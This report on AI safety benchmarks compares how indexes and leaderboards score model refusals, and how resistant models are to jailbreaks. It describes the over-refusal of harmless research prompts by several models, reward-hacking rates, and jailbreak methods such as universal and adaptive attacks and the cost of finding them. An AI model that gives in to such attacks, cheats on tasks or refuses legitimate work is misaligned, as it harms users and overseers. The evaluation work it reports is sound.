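In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from four developers. Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all requests about chemical weapons and explosives. With jailbreaks, some models kept refusing, while others complied hundreds of times.

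### What is known about AA-Safety-Adversarial

Artificial Analysis says its test checks whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". Several details that can change a model's result are unclear: where the harmful requests come from, which families of techniques the test uses, how many times each request is tried, how the answers are graded and whether the prompts are private.

The choice of attack techniques matters because models have different weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues found no attack that worked well on every model and no defence that stopped every attack. One model may refuse a harmful request framed as an invented story but answer one written in disguised text, while another does the reverse. A test that used more stories than disguised text would favour the first model.

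The rule for counting attempts could matter even more. Suppose the test disguises each request in ten ways, and the model has a 95% chance of refusing each version. If every answer counts separately, the refusal rate is 95%. If a request counts as refused only when the model refuses all ten versions, and the ten outcomes are independent, the rate is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Both rules are defensible, but the second better reflects an attack, because an attacker needs only one success.

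The measured attack success rate also depends on how answers are graded. Mazeika and colleagues found that many graders in use at the time handled unusual answers poorly, such as a refusal followed by the requested help. When graders searched for set phrases, changing where the test cut off the answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

If the same requests appear elsewhere in the index in plain form, Artificial Analysis could report how far each model's refusal rate falls under attack. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* uses a similar measure, the "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable answers to plain requests minus the share under publicly known attacks. Artificial Analysis would need to report the gap alongside both rates, because a model that scores 80% both times has no gap but is less safe than one that drops eight points, from 98% to 90%.

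Artificial Analysis' handling of its other tests suggests that it keeps at least some of the prompts private. Its *AI Model Evaluations* labels several of the company's own tests as private, including AA-Briefcase, which covers office work, and AA-Omniscience, which covers factual recall. Others, such as AA-3D, don't have that label.

Keeping test prompts secret is especially useful for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues expected attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers block exact prompts that circulate widely, so they wrote a new version of each attack based on the same idea. If Artificial Analysis used public prompts unchanged, a high refusal rate might mainly show that developers had already seen them. Training against known attacks can still bring real improvement, though. A model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against automated attacks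 became much better at resisting a wide range of them.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The phrase "common adversarial techniques" suggests a fixed set of disguised prompts, like the one Knight and colleagues wrote for FORTRESS. With a fixed set, every model gets the same prompts however it responds, which keeps the comparison fair and makes it practical to test dozens of models. But a determined person who gets a refusal reads the reply, changes something and tries again.

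Timm and colleagues distinguish fixed from adaptive attacks by whether the attack depends on the target's responses. An attack that uses a language model to rewrite a request is still fixed if that model gets no information about how the target responded. An attack with a second message is also fixed if that message was written in advance. An adaptive attack, which they call dynamic, queries the target repeatedly and uses the results to improve the next attempt.

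Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. But they cost far more to run, because each requires its own search against a live model. FAR.AI left them out of its leaderboard for that reason, so the leaderboard has a limitation that AA-Safety-Adversarial probably shares.

Continuing an attack over several messages can be enough to change how models rank. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 closed models on 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over a conversation, and the models rank differently on the two sets. Cisco has a commercial interest in bad results, which might bias its account of how often models fail but is less likely to explain the change in ranking. If AA-Safety-Adversarial uses only single prompts, the model with the best result may not be the one that best resists longer attacks.

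### From one attempt to twenty

An attacker can also gain a lot by just trying again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a similar rate, 5.7%, for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons.

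| Attempts | 5% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Raising a model's refusal rate from 95% to 99% increases the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from 14 to 69.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula's result can be too high or too low. Success rates may vary widely between requests even when they average 5%. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. After 20 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with 44% of them, compared with the 64% the formula gives. In the extreme case, a model might always answer one request in 20 and always refuse the rest, so repeated attempts would gain nothing.

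Sending the same prompt again may also be useless. Mazeika and colleagues set their models to always give the same answer to a given prompt, so 20 identical attempts would produce the same result as one. Commercial chatbots usually vary their answers, so a repeated prompt has some chance of working.

An attacker who works out why one attempt failed has a better chance with the next, and a method that works once may work for many other requests. The attacker can also move to another model. But a long run of refused requests about explosives is conspicuous, and a developer that notices it can close the account. Nobody can do this when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

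### The price of a reliable attack

A refusal rate averaged over techniques can hide a serious weakness. In a test with 20 techniques, one model might refuse every request under 19 of them and comply with every request under the last, while another complies with 5% of the requests under each. Both refuse 95% of requests overall, but anyone who discovers the technique that works on the first model can get its help with any request in the test.

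FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, tests for holes of this kind and estimates what it costs to find one. It counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Timm and colleagues put together 360 requests, 72 for each area. Half ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half have a plainly harmful purpose. The team then assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced specialist designed the other 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a few requests and used the full set only for attacks that did well.

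The costs are for random search:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The most expensive models to break therefore cost at least 240 times as much as the cheapest. For cyber requests alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for Grok. The two highest figures are lower bounds, because 1,000 failed attacks don't prove that no attack would work. They show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about three in 1,000.

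These costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without one would have to build it, while a skilled attacker would make fewer failed attempts. Of the specialist's attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% of the random attacks.

The specialist mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently. The success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the five areas and the two weaker models. This is good evidence that low-effort, fixed tests are useful, since even random attacks showed where a weak model was weakest. They couldn't show whether Claude or GPT was stronger, because none succeeded against either.

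The counts are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated graders, and the team compared the graders' combined verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people considered safe, but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73% and fall below the 75% line. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between companies, though, because attacks on Claude and GPT rarely succeeded in trial runs with slightly older models.

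The gap also lasted from one generation of models to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in only one of the five areas, biology, where the specialist's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for the older model and none for the newer one.

Unlike the Safety Index, FAR.AI's leaderboard scores only harmful requests, so over-refusal costs a model nothing.

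### What resistance to common techniques implies

FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and AA-Safety-Adversarial should be read the same way. A bad result is strong evidence of weak protection. FAR.AI says that an attacker could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching, and that defences already exist against every weakness it found.

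A good result suggests the model will stop most people who copy a trick from a forum and give up after a few refusals. This protection is useful because copying a trick takes no skill. It may be most of the protection a bank's help desk needs, since its model has little dangerous knowledge that a customer couldn't find elsewhere. For a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, a single success by a patient attacker might matter more than thousands of refusals, and testing a fixed set of common techniques can't rule that out.

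Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attack techniques in future versions of the index. Refusal rates would then probably fall even for models that hadn't changed, so a lower score on a later version of the index wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had become less safe.

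## How refusals and answers become one score

Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate, R, and the compliance rate, C, into the Safety Index score using a refusal-weighted mean. It is unclear how much extra weight refusals get, which type of mean the company uses, and how it combines the results for different tests and harms.

The simplest rule that fits the description is a weighted arithmetic mean:

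S = wR + (1 − w)C

S is the score, and w is the weight on refusals, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The formula and the weight of 0.7 in the examples that follow are illustrative.

Artificial Analysis publishes every weight in its Intelligence Index. One part of that index, the factual recall test AA-Omniscience, involves a similar balance. Accuracy counts for 10% of the total score, and not guessing when the model doesn't know counts for another 5%. The company adds the two, so a model that declined every question would still get a third of the test's points. This suggests that the company is willing to use arithmetic means, but the Safety Index may work differently.

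### Arithmetic and harmonic means

The main alternative is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low:

H = 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C)

If either rate is zero, H is zero. The four imaginary models from the start of the report show the difference:

| Imaginary model | R | C | Arithmetic, w = 0.5 | Arithmetic, w = 0.7 | Harmonic, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
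| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Looks at what the request is for | 90 | 85 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The choice of mean hardly changes the score of a model that does well at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but it matters a lot for a model that does very well at one and very badly at the other. Under the arithmetic mean, where w is the weight on refusing harmful requests, a program that refuses everything scores w, and one that answers everything scores 1 − w.

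An arithmetic mean with extra weight on refusals therefore rewards blanket refusal. At w = 0.7, a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones gains four points for every ten-point increase in its refusal rate. The program that refuses everything scores 70, which is higher than the 67 for a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones.

A harmonic mean rewards improvement in the weaker rate, which can reverse the intended priority. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, an extra point of compliance raises its harmonic score slightly more than an extra point of refusal, even when refusal has a weight of w = 0.7.

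HiveTrace uses harmonic means on its leaderboard of guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe content the filter lets through and the share of harmful content the filter catches. It then takes the harmonic mean across related datasets, so that a good result on an easy dataset can't hide a poor one on a hard dataset.

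### Combining five tests and several harms

The Safety Index also has to combine results from easy and hard tests. Suppose it had 900 harmful prompts about hacking and 100 about child safety, and a model refused 99% of the hacking prompts but only 60% of the child safety prompts. Counting every prompt equally gives a refusal rate of 95.1%, which would badly mislead a company that wants a model for teenagers. Counting each harm equally gives 79.5%, and taking the harmonic mean of the two refusal rates gives 74.7%.

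The order of the steps can also affect the score. A model might refuse all harmful requests and answer half the harmless ones in one test, then refuse half the harmful requests and answer all the harmless ones in another. Averaging each rate across the tests first gives 75% for both rates, and so a score of 75 with either an arithmetic or a harmonic mean. Scoring each test first and then averaging the scores still gives 75 with arithmetic means, but 67 with equally weighted harmonic means.

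Scoring each test separately also requires every test to include both harmful and harmless requests, and AA-Safety-Adversarial may have only harmful ones. A chart in the launch article plots refusal rate against intelligence, so Artificial Analysis calculates an overall refusal rate for each model. That would fit averaging the rates across tests before combining them into one score, but it doesn't prove that the company does this.

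### A real trade-off: training Nemotron

Scale AI's safety training of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning shows how the weight affects whether a change counts as progress. Scale AI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, using dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. It then added artificial tasks and worked examples of reasoning, and continued with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

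With reasoning on, the whole process lowered the model's FORTRESS risk score. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, did not drop.

To apply the formula, treat 100 minus the risk score as a stand-in for R and 100 minus the over-refusal score as C. Scale AI says the first stage added no refusals, so the middle row assumes that over-refusal stayed at 8.0%:

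| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Stand-in for R | C | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 74.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| After all stages | 84.7 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 85.5 |

Overall, R rises by 10.5 points and C falls by 4.5, so the score changes by 10.5w − 4.5(1 − w), or 15w − 4.5. The training therefore raises the score whenever w is above 0.3. At equal weights, most of the gain came from the first stage, which did not lower C. The later stages added 5.5 points to R and took 4.5 from C, so they raise the score only when w is above 0.45. A developer who cared more about harmless requests, and so set w below 0.45, would have stopped after the first stage.

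The risk score from Knight and colleagues is not a refusal rate, so Nemotron's result could have improved partly because the model gave vaguer answers. The full training would still raise any refusal-weighted arithmetic mean if the true refusal rate rose by at least 4.5 points.

Scale AI's profiling experiment provides real refusal rates, though the index does not yet cover profiling. Training raised Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's refusal rate on profiling requests from 8% to 59%, and the model completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises from 53.9 to 79.4 and the harmonic mean from 14.8 to 74.2. Only the harmonic mean is low enough before training to reflect that Bolt complied with almost every request.

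Bolt refused slightly more harmless requests on a separate over-refusal benchmark, a side effect the lawful versions didn't reveal. Its measured compliance therefore depended on which harmless requests Scale AI tried. The training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186. If developers can change refusals so cheaply, the weight in a prominent index may affect how they train their models as well as how those models rank.

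### Youden's J and the RefusalBench results

Youden's J, a measure that statisticians use for medical tests, is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. With the rates as fractions,

J = R − (1 − C) = R + C − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect model. It is twice the equally weighted arithmetic mean minus 1, so the two always rank models in the same order. J's advantage is that a score of 0 means a model's refusals don't depend on whether a request is harmful.

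Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used J to compare how models handle biological research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work but name different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (which the researchers call benign), one from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on the American list of dangerous agents (dual-use). The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, and added 15 control prompts that any model should refuse.

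Nine models on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard refused the control prompts in at least 95% of attempts, but their refusal rates on the benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. Judged only on refusals of dangerous requests, these models would seem about equally good.

The table applies different rules to seven models from the leaderboard, some of which now have newer versions. R comes from the control prompts and C from the benign ones.

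| Model | R | C | Youden's J | Arithmetic, w = 0.7 | Arithmetic, w = 0.9 | Harmonic, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 96 | 0.92 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| GLM-5 | 73 | 100 | 0.73 | 81 | 76 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 90 | 97 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 23 | 0.23 | 77 | 92 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14 | 100 | 0.14 | 40 | 23 | 19 |
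| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 73 | 91 | 25 |

Grok comes first under every rule, but the order of the other models varies a lot between rules. Kimi K2.6 refuses 91% of the benign prompts and comes last on J. An arithmetic mean ranks Kimi above GLM-5 when w is above about 0.77, even though GLM-5 answers all the benign prompts and refuses nearly three quarters of the dangerous ones.

A heavy weight on refusals can also hide a model getting worse. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused nearly all the control prompts, so there was no measurable gain in safety there. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while the arithmetic score would fall by 13 points at w = 0.7 and only 4 at w = 0.9. A ranking by overall refusal rate would have shown an improvement, because that rate rose from 75% to 91%.

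Such changes may not come from the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code. They interpret this as a sign that the refusals depend more on the company's interface than on each model's reasoning.

The definition of a harmful request can matter more than the formula. When Weidener and colleagues calculated J from the dual-use prompts instead of the control prompts, Grok scored 0.79. By the same method, Gemini 3.1 Pro would drop from 0.92 to 0.13, because it refuses only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Whether that is a failure is debatable, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Artificial Analysis avoids many such disputes by starting with harms it considers to have no legitimate use.

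All these rules handle partial help poorly, because the two rates can count a response only as a refusal or as help. In the paper, half of the 18 leading models sometimes hedged and then partly helped with dual-use prompts.

### Distance from a perfect score

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, faced a related problem when they combined safety with general ability for 26 models. They rejected the simple average because it rewards a model just as much for improving one score and ignoring the other as for improving both. They measured how far each model was from a perfect result on both:

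D = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The scores x and y range from 0 to 1, as does D. Li and colleagues used the formula for safety and ability, but it works equally well with R and C. A model that refuses everything and one that answers everything would then each score 0.29, while one that refuses half of all requests at random would score 0.50. The formula penalizes lopsided models less than a harmonic mean, which gives the first two zero, and more than an equally weighted arithmetic mean, which gives all three 0.50.

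Squaring the shortfalls makes the larger one count for more. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, a small gain in the share of harmless requests answered raises the score 20 times as much as an equal gain in refusals. That encourages balance, but it is a strange way to treat grave harms, because going from 98% to 99% refusals halves the number of harmful answers.

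An arithmetic mean also gives no extra weight to those last points. Raising the refusal rate from 55% to 59% adds as much to the score as raising it from 95% to 99%, although the first change prevents about 9% of harmful answers and the second prevents 80%. The second improvement is the bigger obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying. An index for the most serious harms could reflect this by scoring the proportional drop in harmful answers.

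### How much more refusals should count

The best argument for giving refusals of harmful requests more weight is that answering a harmful request is harder to undo than refusing a harmless one. Someone whose harmless question is refused can usually reword it, look elsewhere or ask another model, but instructions for a weapon can't be taken back once a model has given them.

A simple calculation turns this into a weight. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, h the average damage from answering one, and b the average cost of refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

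q(1 − R)h + (1 − q)(1 − C)b.

Ranking models from the lowest cost to the highest gives the same order as the arithmetic mean with

w = qh / (qh + (1 − q)b).

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. If answering it does 10,000 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, w is about 0.5. If it does 100,000 times as much damage, w is about 0.91. Few people could say confidently which is closer to the truth, but choosing one over the other would reverse the order of several models in the RefusalBench table.

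The calculation also favors the arithmetic mean over the harmonic mean, at least when the harms from errors add up. It suggests that a model that refuses everything can deserve a good score. For questions about making nerve agents, a program that never answers might well be better than a knowledgeable model that occasionally helps the wrong person. A harmonic mean is more useful as protection against developers who try to raise their scores by making their models refuse everything.

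Wrong refusals do more harm in some settings than in others. Weidener and colleagues point out that models increasingly run research tasks with many steps, where a single refusal can stop the whole task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a wrong refusal, only about 60% of such tasks would finish. Weidener and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

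The shares and losses therefore differ between users. A drug company's researchers ask many alarming questions for good reasons, so q is small and b is large. A homework helper for children can refuse questions about explosives with little loss. The right weight may also differ between harms for the same user, and a single w can't reflect that.

These differences are a good reason to publish both rates for each harm and let users set the weight. If one model has both the higher refusal rate and the higher compliance rate, it scores higher at any weight. Otherwise, the two models tie when w equals the gap in compliance divided by the sum of the gaps in refusal and compliance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 in the RefusalBench table, that is 32 / (27 + 32), or about 0.54. A buyer choosing between them only has to decide whether refusals deserve more weight than that.

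A fixed weight gives developers a common target and stops each of them from advertising the weight that makes its own model look best. Artificial Analysis can keep these advantages and still show the two rates beside one official score, as long as it also states the weight and the type of mean.

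## How models were tested and what the launch results show

A model's refusal and compliance rates depend on any filters between the model and its user. To simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model", Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through first-party endpoints, with any filters the developers run there, and ran open-weight models locally without filters.

The reasoning is that a determined person will take the easiest route. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of GLM-5.2, whose developer can protect only the version it hosts.

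### One request on two routes

The developer of a proprietary model can limit who uses its endpoint to request, for example, a program that steals saved passwords from a bank's customers. Before a request is sent, the developer can refuse to open an account or reserve some abilities for customers it has vetted. If the request does arrive, a classifier can block it before the main model processes it.

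If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its safety training. It may also give an answer that doesn't work, because the developer removed dangerous material from its training data. If it does write a working program, another classifier can block the answer or cut it off partway. Even after a successful answer, the developer can notice repeated requests about stolen passwords from the same account and close that account.

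When a model runs on a local machine, only its training can stop a harmful request. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, calls data filtering and safety training model-level safeguards, which are part of the downloaded model. Monitoring and access control are deployment-level safeguards, which depend on whoever runs the model.

A determined user could also alter the model itself, which Artificial Analysis does not do. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the protections of all 21 open-weight models they tested by modifying the models.

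### How much filters can add

Let m be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses by itself, and f the share of the remaining ones that the filters block. The refusal rate of the whole service is

R = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − f).

Filters also make mistakes. If the model would answer a share c of harmless requests, and the filters wrongly block a share g of those, the compliance rate is

C = c(1 − g).

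The table applies these formulas to two imaginary models, with filters that block 90% of the harmful requests each model would otherwise answer and 4% of the harmless ones. The score is the same illustrative arithmetic mean as before, with a weight of 0.7 on refusals.

| Imaginary model | R | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safety training, no filters | 80 | 95 | 84.5 |
| Weak safety training, with filters | 98 | 91.2 | 96.0 |
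| Strong safety training, no filters | 98 | 95 | 97.1 |
| Strong safety training, with filters | 99.8 | 91.2 | 97.2 |

The filters add about 11 points to the first model's score and almost nothing to the second's, because the second model gives few harmful answers for them to prevent. Running open-weight models without filters therefore lowers scores most for those with weak safety training. Real filters may add less on adversarial prompts, since wording that hides a harmful request from the model may also hide it from the filter.

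### Open models behind a company's own filters

The main objection to these test conditions is that they compare a filtered service with an unfiltered model, while many companies would add their own filters to an open model. If a bank used an open model for its help desk, customers could use it only through that help desk, and couldn't download the bank's copy or switch off its filters. The unfiltered model's score may therefore understate how safe the bank's system is.

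The firms behind the risk taxonomy expect companies to add such protection. The guidance Scovetta presented includes controls, and Cisco's tools in Model Risk Bench can check content and inspect a model's tool calls, as IT之家 reported. A company that followed this advice would run an open model under conditions quite different from the index's.

Still, Artificial Analysis would have trouble choosing a single filter. Companies use different ones, and the score would partly reflect the filter Artificial Analysis picked. Some legitimate users also have no outside filter, such as the defence analyst in Scale AI's example, who works on an isolated network.

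Artificial Analysis could make the comparison fairer by also testing open-weight models through their developers' hosted services, where these exist. Buyers could then compare services, and the difference between a model's hosted and local scores would show how much the developer's protections add. Comparing only the models themselves is harder, because outsiders usually can't run a proprietary model without its developer's filters.

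### Refusals by the interface and by the model

In its launch article, Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. It is unclear what share of refusals came from each, or how the index counts blocked calls, partial answers and requests that a weaker model handled instead.

How the tester counts blocked calls could change both rates. When a filter blocks a request, the tester's software may get an error code and no text. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, the filter blocks 60 and the model refuses 30 and answers 10. Counting the blocks as refusals gives a refusal rate of 90%. Discarding them as failed calls leaves 30 refusals out of 40 requests, or 75%.

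Suppose the same service gets 100 harmless requests. The filter blocks 10, and the model refuses 5 and answers 85. The compliance rate is 85% if the blocks count as refusals and about 94% if they don't. Counting them is better for an index meant to show what users get, since the user goes without an answer either way. The split between blocks and refusals matters more to a developer who wants to reduce wrong refusals, because adjusting a filter is different work from retraining a model.

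An answer that a filter cuts off partway is harder to classify. If the service sends text as the model writes it, the user may already have several useful steps when the filter stops the answer, so counting every interrupted answer as a refusal would overstate the protection.

Another complication is fallback, in which safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this arrangement in June 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Artificial Analysis' general ranking, *Comparison of Models*, lists the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)", so Artificial Analysis treats the combination as the product it is testing.

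The natural rule for the Safety Index would be to grade whatever answer the user finally gets. A harmless question that the weaker model answers would count towards compliance, and a harmful one that it refuses would count as a refusal. The result would then be a score for the service, and a buyer could learn little from it about how the stronger model behaves by itself. The compliance rate would also not reflect any loss of quality when the weaker model takes over.

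### The settings behind a model's name

Artificial Analysis' ranking also lists Claude Opus 5 twice, at the settings "max" and "xhigh", which control how much effort the model puts into an answer. Such settings can affect safety as much as training does. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, Scale AI's extra safety training lowered its FORTRESS risk score only to 38.1. Before that training, the model had scored much lower, at 25.8, when it reasoned first.

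A buyer who plans to turn off reasoning to save time or money should look for a score at that setting, because the same model's score at maximum effort could be badly misleading.

### The launch charts

The results in the launch article are from 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis keeps them separate from its live leaderboard, which adds newer models, so a model's position may differ between the two. At launch, the company published four charts: the Safety Index, a version for open-weight models only, the Safety Index against intelligence, and the refusal rate against intelligence.

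It is unclear which models scored highest and lowest at launch, what refusal and compliance rates produced their scores, and how the open-weight models ranked. The main chart showed 26 of the 56 models tested, so the best and worst models on it were not necessarily the best and worst overall.

The open-weight chart offers the cleanest comparison because every model in it ran without filters. If one model scores well above another there, the difference probably comes from training or from a setting such as reasoning.

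The two charts that use the company's Intelligence Index need more care. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis gave these scores for some of the leading models:

| Model and setting | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the top open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Version 5 of the index widened the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

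That gap can distort a chart of safety against intelligence. The most capable models are proprietary and are tested with their filters on, while the less capable open-weight models are tested without filters. More intelligent models would therefore tend to score higher on safety even if intelligence itself had no effect on it. A better test for a real link is whether it also appears among the open-weight models alone.

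The chart of refusal rates also flatters overcautious models, because it ignores harmless requests.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a security company and one of the taxonomy's partners, publishes its own results for recent models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the test items private so they stay out of training data, and publish every result.

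The tracker groups its general risks under almost the same five headings as the taxonomy: security, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias. It adds chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as catastrophic risks. It also tests for sycophancy and dark patterns, which Artificial Analysis has left for later.

The two benchmarks closest to the Safety Index test whether jailbreaks can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Some attacks use a single message and others a whole conversation. The result is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and each benchmark covers 54 models. A third benchmark measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the figures for three proprietary models with reports dated 17 and 18 November (lower is better):

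| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, and those seeking help with biological weapons succeeded twice as often. In July, FAR.AI's leaderboard also showed older Google models to be more vulnerable than older OpenAI models, so the difference probably doesn't depend on one company's choice of attacks.

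The three models rank in the same order for reward hacking, but the gap is wider, with Neon cheating ten times as often as Astra. The Safety Index doesn't test for cheating, though cheating is closer than misuse to the incidents Artificial Analysis cites when introducing the index.

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are attacking. It has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes. In the round from 16 to 27 November, which included 24 models, attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

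The tracker and the Safety Index both treat misuse as measurable for each model, and both test refusals under attack. They could still rank the same models differently, for three main reasons.

Gray Swan's two misuse benchmarks count only successful attacks, so refusing harmless requests doesn't hurt a model's results. Gray Swan's figures also come from prompts that developers can't study in advance, while most of the index is based on public tests. The two weapons benchmarks cover a narrower set of harms than the index. A developer that guards closely against weapons requests but less closely against self-harm requests could therefore do better on Gray Swan's benchmarks than on the index.

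A reader also can't convert one company's figures into the other's. An attempt may be a long conversation built around a proven jailbreak, while a harmful request in the index may be a single blunt question, so a 1.4% chance of success per attempt is not equivalent to a refusal rate of 98.6%.

### Differences among open-weight models

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in the tracker's tests of models working as agents. The non-profit SaferAI found a starker contrast in the summer. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, The Next Web reported, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. A model that refuses that much may also refuse legitimate work.

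Open-weight models differ widely, which an average for the group doesn't show. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published a safety leaderboard for 15 of these models on 3 December. It picked 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to each model five times in a test environment with no internet connection. Other models judged whether each answer helped.

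On average, the models went along with about 15% of attempts, as ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reported:

| Model | Complied, per attempt |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

All of these models were given the same test under the same conditions, so a missing filter can't explain why one complied 12 times as often as another. Kimi, the most capable open-weight model in the October Intelligence Index, had the second-lowest compliance rate. An open-weight model therefore doesn't necessarily do poorly, at least if nobody has tampered with it.

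Arena's repeated attempts were far from independent. If each attempt on MiniMax M3.1 Flash had a separate 44.2% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed for about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, and for all 15 models together it was 28.8%. The models therefore seem to refuse some requests reliably and comply with others.

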